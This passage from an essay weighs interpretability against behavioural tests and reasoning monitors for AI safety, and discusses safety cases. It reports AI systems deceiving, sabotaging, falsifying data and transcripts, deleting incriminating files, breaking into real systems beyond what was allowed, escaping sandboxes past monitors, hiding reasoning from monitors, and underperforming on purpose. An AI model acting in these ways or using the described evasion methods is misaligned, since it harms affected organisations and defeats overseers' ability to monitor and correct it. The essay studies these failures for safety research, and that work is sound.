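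The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer would already predict. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

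Across all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel, but much of the loss comes from one tool, which steers models towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent. The other four tools gained an average of about 3 points, compared with 16 to 22 for the best black-box tools.

Interpretability can find a behaviour that ordinary questions usually miss and still add little, because other behavioural tests may find it too. Some models, for example, were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, but text completion and prefilling, which don't look inside the model, each raised it to 15.

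The comparison was somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The SAEs, activation oracles and logit lens read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the agent could aim the best black-box tools at whatever it suspected. The agent also missed useful evidence from the white-box tools. When a model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

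The lead of black-box tools may not carry over to real flaws either. It came mostly from models trained on documents, where text completion succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs, probably because the models reproduced text like their training documents. Among models trained on conversations and given the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group best resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted.

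### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

Nobody planted a flaw in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As described earlier, the model behaved well in Anthropic's tests but often recognised them as tests, and it behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed that recognition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives results for three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
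|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptations to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

For the temptations, the researchers tried suppressing 14 directions in the model's activations that they suspected of representing evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the scenario was fictional and one stating that it was real. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, but for most of them the model took misaligned actions in only 0% to 5% of scenarios. The 8–9% rate is the highest of many results, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

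As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply a result of disturbing the model. The steering may still have impaired the model's judgement. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted files that incriminated it, without any of the written reasoning that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic accepts that degraded reasoning could explain this.

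The audit found a problem that the test scores had missed, but it was modest and already partly visible. Testers could read in the model's answers that it suspected it was being tested. By steering the model, they estimated that this suspicion affected its behaviour a little in some scenarios and not at all in others. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor. Testers could answer the same question without access to the model's internals if they can build more realistic scenarios.

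### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Unlike steering, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require researchers to guess which concept matters. An NLA has two models. The verbaliser describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training on examples. They show snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it to guess what a model reading them would be thinking about. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This training alone gives a reconstruction score of about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

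Reinforcement learning then improves the score. For an activation *h*, the verbaliser writes a description *z*, the reconstructor turns it into *R*(*z*), and the verbaliser receives

reward = −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). The description "a rhyme about a rabbit" leads the reconstructor to (0.5, 0.8), and "a recipe with carrots" leads it to (0.8, 0.6). The squared errors are

(0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.01

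(0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08

The first description gets the higher reward, so training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like it. Training also brings the reconstructor's output closer to *h*. A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from writing unreadable text. In early experiments that skipped the first stage, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

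### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA text mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the answer began. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

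In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The text referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Circuit tracing supported the first part of this account.

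In both cases the behaviour was visible in what the model wrote, and an automated behavioural audit had caught the second. NLAs helped explain the problems but did not discover them. The explanations are valuable because a developer who knows the cause of a problem can remove it.

A better example of what behavioural tests miss is a model suspecting that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA text at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They found signs of this awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

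Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that NLAs detect something real, although the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In one evaluation, a blackmail scenario, reading the response worked better. The model openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA measure showed, because the 50 random points usually missed the relevant passage.

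NLAs have also provided evidence about intent. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes how Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have been able to change, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. The NLA text described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A careful reader of the log could have found the edit, but the model's comments would have suggested a harmless explanation.

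### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went back to the model with the hidden motive and tested whether NLAs could reveal that motive without the training data. An automated auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with NLAs and in less than 3% with only other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA text that described this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the model's motive for adding it.

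A success rate of 13% is more useful than it sounds if auditors can repeat the investigation. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

compared with about 26% at a rate of 3% per run. But the auditors would still have to recognise the correct report among ten, most of which would be wrong.

The advantage depended on the set-up. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and a real auditor would not know in advance which layer to choose. NLAs raised the auditor's success rate when it could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when it could search only the first-stage data. They helped it find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it discovered. After checking 22 reports by hand, the researchers had adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from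 internals. This seems reasonable but may have favoured NLAs.

The result is also hard to interpret because the NLA started as a copy of the model under study, so it already contained information about the invented Oxford study. The NLA text may therefore reveal information the model contains without showing that the model used it when writing the recipe. The text would still give an auditor a strong lead.

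### When the explanation may be invented

Readers usually have no way to check an NLA's account of a model's motives. The NLA's claims about the text the model was reading are easier to check, and many are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were accurate 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at several points in the text are more likely to be true.

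*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers trained two NLAs on a small Qwen model, one starting from Claude's honest guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. After reinforcement learning, the honest version scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the false version 0.68, although only 0.7% of the false version's claims were accurate. Even in the honest version, accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

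No developer would start an NLA from deliberate falsehoods, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate than either of these. But the result means a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. If Claude's initial guesses about what models think were wrong in some consistent way, later training might not correct them. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial guess, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps.

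Activation oracles, the related method from *AuditBench*, answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that they can uncover misalignment or secret knowledge added by fine-tuning, even though they were not trained on such tasks. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, had less success with publicly released oracles for Qwen models. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, the oracles gave confident but invented details.

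An oracle can also seem to decode a model's reasoning when it has only recovered nearby words from the activation. To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a Qwen model logic and maths problems, some of which lacked essential information. They collected 54 short phrases that appeared word for word in its reasoning about both complete and incomplete problems, where the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

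In another test, the model changed its answer to please a user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle scored 0.60 at telling these responses from ordinary ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe scored 0.77, though that is probably too high because the researchers tested it on the same examples they trained it on.

The oracles did better at tasks closer to their training. One detected that researchers were weakly steering a model towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data made oracles modestly but significantly less vague and less prone to invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect NLAs to guess less because they receive no question that hints at an answer. For now, both methods are better suited to suggesting explanations that researchers then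 test by other means.

### What investigators used after real failures

People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy by using the model, and OpenAI corrected it in 2025 without any published use of the model's internals. OpenAI said at the time that its checks before release had not included a specific test for sycophancy. Behavioural testing therefore missed the problem, though a simple test for sycophancy could probably have caught it.

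Anthropic used a wider range of methods in 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they often repeated this in their written reasoning. In July, Anthropic accepted that they had believed it. After a fuller assessment in September, it withdrew that conclusion and decided that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

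Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box methods. The investigators mainly read the models' reasoning and actions. They also restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model did not meaningfully change its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

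The investigators also examined Mythos 5's activations, which "weakly" suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state justified. This agrees with the other evidence but would not have been convincing alone. Evidence from inside the model was needed because its written reasoning was misleading. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

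Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, so the immediate remedy, as with GPT-4o, was a better behavioural test.

The published investigations of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, seem not to have used model internals. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI (METR, 2026). According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. Henry and Fortune may have used different versions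 of OpenAI's report, since Henry gives its length as 51 pages and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 37.

Even if Henry is right, the reports can't show that interpretability would have failed, because METR had no chance to try it. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says its current monitor, which checks written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running at the time.

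The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Henry reports that METR found agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and that it could not rule out better forgeries. Activations would have given the investigators a record that did not depend on what the agents wrote, but only if OpenAI had saved the activations or kept the model available to rerun.

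## Will the direct methods keep working without interpretability?

Critics who would move people from interpretability to testing and monitoring assume that behavioural tests and models' written reasoning will stay informative. Both still revealed serious problems in late 2026, but OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that the newest models were harder to monitor than earlier ones.

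### What direct methods catch today

A reasoning monitor is usually a language model that reads the reasoning another model writes as it works. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Someone who sees only a model's actions may be unable to tell sabotage from a mistake.

OpenAI used such a monitor before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write the final turn with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's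 secret token and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission.

Behavioural tests also found problems, and in one case showed that a clearer instruction mostly fixed the problem. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inventing fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

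Direct methods can also cover a lot of material. After Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some runs with internet access.

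### Reasoning that models no longer write down

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how people audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, it warned that the foundations of this work would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, AISI had tracked several of these foundations in its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

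One of AISI's measures is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers a wider range of tasks and puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The uncertainty is large because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Even so, the same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Segerie had relied on a similar expectation, that a model would need to write down any plan as complicated as a takeover. A 40-minute maths problem is much simpler than such a plan,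 but the gap is closing faster than forecasters expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it always gives the right token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4; at 1/3 it is 3. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing, and that some changes to a model's architecture also helped. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

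Lower perplexity is much of what developers aim for in pretraining, so the critics can't treat the loss of written reasoning as a simple mistake to correct.

### Reasoning that models can shape

A model might also write reasoning that misleads its monitor. To measure this ability, OpenAI gives models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at following these instructions and called the result good news. Six months later, it compared three models on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told not to think about a trivia question in its reasoning, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

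A trivia question may need no written reasoning. For harder tasks that do need it, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. Because the test measures what Astra can do when asked, it also doesn't show what Astra does unprompted.

OpenAI therefore tested ordinary behaviour as well. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question and checked whether it changed the model's answers. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the opinion had influenced it. Astra's answers shifted, but in its reasoning it often gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. Across all the tests, monitors that read only reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

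This makes the comparison of 34 flags with 73 less reassuring. The monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could come from cases the monitor missed, although Astra also did better than Sol in tests that scored the models' actions.

Monitors that see a model's actions have held up better. OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's services while doing a real coding task. Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that could see everything. OpenAI's production system did less well, and sometimes failed to give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team.

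AISI's results on escapes from sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, were less comforting. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an action-only monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had told the model to escape and used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The 45% also leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. As a share of all runs, the rate was

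0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

凤凰网 also reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A better sandbox therefore makes escape harder and forces a model to leave more evidence.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can make written reasoning less reliable by trying to improve it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test with a shortcut, such as copying in the expected answer, and 0.6 points on average for solving the problem properly. Its developer subtracts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The expected rewards are

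proper solution: 0.6

shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

shortcut, not mentioned: 1

With the penalty, a shortcut that the model discusses openly earns less reward than a proper solution, as the developer wanted. But taking the shortcut without mentioning it in the reasoning earns the most reward, so training pushes the model towards doing that.

Google did something similar by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that depended on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed these, and anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

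Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The finding applies to one training run, but it shows how a developer can lose a safety signal while the signal appears to improve. It also suggests that although a monitor can reveal a problem in a model's reasoning, training the model until the monitor stops flagging it may only teach the model to leave the problem out of its reasoning.

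In a similar accident, OpenAI gave programs grading some of its models during training access to the models' reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Anthropic made the same kind of mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The damage probably depends on how directly the grading rewards a model for leaving something out of its reasoning.

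### Tests that models recognise

Behavioural tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned being evaluated at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% did at the maximum. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at the high setting.

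In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose Astra recognised the test in half the runs and behaved perfectly in all of them. Its rate in the remaining runs would be

17 ÷ 5,000 = 0.34%

which is still far below Sol's 36%. But models can recognise a test without mentioning it. If Astra did so in 99% of runs, the 17 cases would all come from the other 100, a rate of 17%. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

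A similar dispute followed an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

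Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. OpenAI built its coding simulation from real conversations, then asked a model to pick the original from pairs of real and simulated runs. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. But Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol even after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness. Realistic tests remain useful, but testers have to keep improving them as models get better at recognizing tests.

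### How the critics can answer

Critics can reply that developers made these models and can choose to make them differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice now has developers file their reporting on monitorability with its AI Office.

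Keeping graders away from written reasoning is the cheapest measure, though three leading companies have failed to do it consistently. Developers can also train models to reason more informatively. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. They measure this by mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

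If two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to fool one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one trained to evade a monitor. The researchers haven't shown that it would work on a model like Astra, which can often reach the answer without writing anything.

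Having models write more would also help, since Astra's reasoning revealed more when it was longer. But requiring 3,000 tokens of reasoning for a task that needs 1,000 would about triple the cost of that reasoning. Google's and Anthropic's monitors showed that a probe adds very little to the cost of running a model. Avoiding architectures that reason well without writing could be a bigger sacrifice, because the developer would give up some of the model's ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing a word. OpenAI told Axios that Astra's shorter reasoning was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

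Access limits avoid many of these problems. A model without internet access can't attack a company over the internet, whatever it leaves out of its reasoning. But limits help much less when the harm lies in the work itself, as when a model deliberately does poor safety research, because the researchers who asked for the work need to use it. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform on tests without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this.

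Developers can also decline to deploy a model they can't monitor. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit, but it has not said where the limit is. It also allows an exception if it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Holding a model back means losing the value of everything it would have done, which could far exceed the cost of developing better probes.

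### Whether white-box tools would survive the same pressures

One clear advantage of white-box tools is that they examine a model's computation, which must include any step the answer depends on, even if the model leaves that step out of its written reasoning. When Astra wrote about sunlight and answered the trivia question, something in its activations must have produced the answer, and a tool that reads activations could in principle find it.

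In practice, the information may be present in a form that no current tool can read. Probes depend on people knowing what to look for, and natural language autoencoders sometimes produce made-up reports. A model designed to do more of its work internally would give these tools more to find, but its computation could also be harder to follow. OpenAI already uses probes as a first filter on its own agents, but says it is still investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives to written reasoning.

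Training a model against a probe could damage the probe, just as Google's penalty damaged written reasoning. Developers could avoid this by following Amodei's advice to keep such tools out of training, but they have already struggled to follow the same rule for written reasoning.

The two kinds of monitoring may also depend on each other. Bakker and Anwar found that their training helped both probes and text monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This may be because a model that spells out its plan also represents the plan more clearly in its activations. If so, probes would become less accurate as models wrote less, and developers who want good white-box monitors would have another reason to preserve readable reasoning.

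## Can interpretability support a claim that a system is safe?

A developer who finds a backdoor in a model can prove that it exists, whatever tool they used to find it, because anyone with access to the model can enter the trigger and watch the model misbehave. But if the developer searches and finds nothing, they can't claim that the model has no backdoor unless they show that the search would probably have found one.

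Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude found three real incidents but missed a fourth, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that there were only three. Anthropic explains that it relied on an agentic search to choose which transcripts to scan, partly because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It noticed the missed incident in August 2026 while assembling transcripts for METR.

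Most of interpretability's successes so far have involved finding or explaining faults. Amodei hopes it will also help developers "set bounds on the range of possible errors", so that people can use AI where even a few mistakes would be very harmful. Setting such bounds would require evidence about undiscovered faults.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers write safety cases for systems such as nuclear power stations and railways. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check. A bank might argue that its chatbot is safe because it can't move money and because a filter blocks requests for help with fraud. A reviewer can then test the filter without judging the whole system.

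A developer might argue that an advanced AI model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests of the model's abilities. These tests fail if the model deliberately underperforms, but its activations might then show that it knew the right answer.

A developer might instead argue that monitors and access limits would stop any attack. Probes fit easily into this argument because engineers can measure how many attacks a probe misses without having to explain how the model works.

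It is much harder to argue that the model would never make an attempt. A model with bad motives can still behave well, so a deeper understanding of the model could matter most here. But the developer would have to show that the tools would have revealed a harmful motive if the model had one.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt at something like a safety case for deployed language models. The report concludes that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. The report was practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

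### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit finds 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a flaw. The audit finds 60 of these flaws and misses 40, so 940 models get a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result has a flaw is

40 ÷ 940 ≈ 4.3%

If the audit finds only 10% of flaws, it misses 90, and 990 models get a clean result:

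90 ÷ 990 ≈ 9.1%

The developer has then learned almost nothing.

| Share of flaws the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

Nobody knows how often audits catch flaws that arise naturally, because researchers calibrate audits on flaws they have planted. In the auditing game described earlier, an automated investigator using natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. At a 13% success rate, one run that found nothing would leave an 8.8% chance of a flaw. But a natural flaw could be easier or harder to find than the motive planted in that model.

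Researchers could try to measure the catch rate on natural flaws that people later discovered by other means. This would probably overestimate the rate, since the flaws that are hardest to find in an audit may also be hard to find by other means, and so never be counted.

The 10% starting figure is also a guess. If the developer had started at 1%, a clean result from the audit that catches 60% of flaws would lower the figure to about 0.4%. Most of the confidence in that 0.4% would come from whatever justified the 1%, so a reviewer would need to examine that justification first.

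A result that flags a flaw is easier to use than a pass, even when the audit makes mistakes. If the audit also flagged 5% of sound models, it would flag 105 of the 1,000 models in total, 60 of them correctly. Investigators could examine all 105 and try to reproduce the fault. They have no similar way to pick out the 40 flawed models among those that passed.

### Why Nanda expects interpretability to miss things

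In May 2025 Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor black-box methods were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, tentatively defining "highly reliable" as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The essay responds to a popular argument that Nanda once believed. It holds that a deceptive AI could easily fake its outputs but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts, so people must rely on interpretability to know whether it is aligned. Nanda accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but thinks people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

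One difficulty is that researchers don't know what a large model is doing, so they can't check an explanation against the right answer and must rely on indirect measures. The test of SAEs on artificial activations, described earlier, showed that those measures can be misleading.

SAEs and similar methods also lose some of the information in a model's activations, and researchers can misread the features that remain. Nanda guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in a model's readable structure rather than in its long tail of special cases, but isn't sure. A sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that interpretability tools can't read it.

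These difficulties are worst when researchers try to prove that something is absent. To rule out a mechanism for deception, they would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and Nanda asks whether that would be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Nanda is more optimistic that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but thinks failing to find any "tells us little".

One reply to the problem of the unexplained remainder is that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any deceptive mechanism in it. Nanda disagrees, at least given what researchers currently count as understanding, because an SAE's reconstruction might carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features. Nanda might accept the argument under a stricter definition, but would still worry that many rules that each make sense could combine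 in unexpected ways. The approach is also a long way off if Hilton is right that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

Nanda is not fully confident in this forecast, since nobody can reliably predict what research will achieve. Large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might find methods that human researchers would not. But a safety case for a model that a developer wants to release now can't rely on methods that don't exist yet.

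### One layer among several

Nanda concludes that developers should treat interpretability as one layer of defence. The proposed uses, such as lightweight probes that trigger more intensive checks and steering models to be less aware that they are being evaluated, don't require a tool that catches everything.

A second layer helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose a model passes the audit that finds 60% of flaws and then passes a behavioural test that also finds 60%. If the two make independent errors, only 16 of the 100 flawed models pass both, along with all 900 sound ones:

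16 ÷ 916 ≈ 1.7%

If the behavioural test misses the same 40 flaws as the audit, the chance stays at 4.3%. Even if the checks were completely independent, a developer would need six of them to bring the chance below 0.1%. This supports adding a white-box method to several behavioural ones, but it doesn't justify expecting near-certainty from the combination.

Nanda also values methods that would help with powerful systems short of superintelligence. These systems may be dangerous, but people have a better chance of evaluating and controlling them. Nanda considered interpretability one reasonable method among several for such systems, and probably not the first choice, because reading their written reasoning seemed an easier place to start. The evidence from late 2026 that written reasoning is becoming less informative weakens the case for that ranking, but it doesn't make interpretability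 any better at proving that something is absent.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A false explanation can do more harm in a safety case than no explanation, because people may act on it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

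*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 places and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 1,000, it will find about 10 responses even when none are real.

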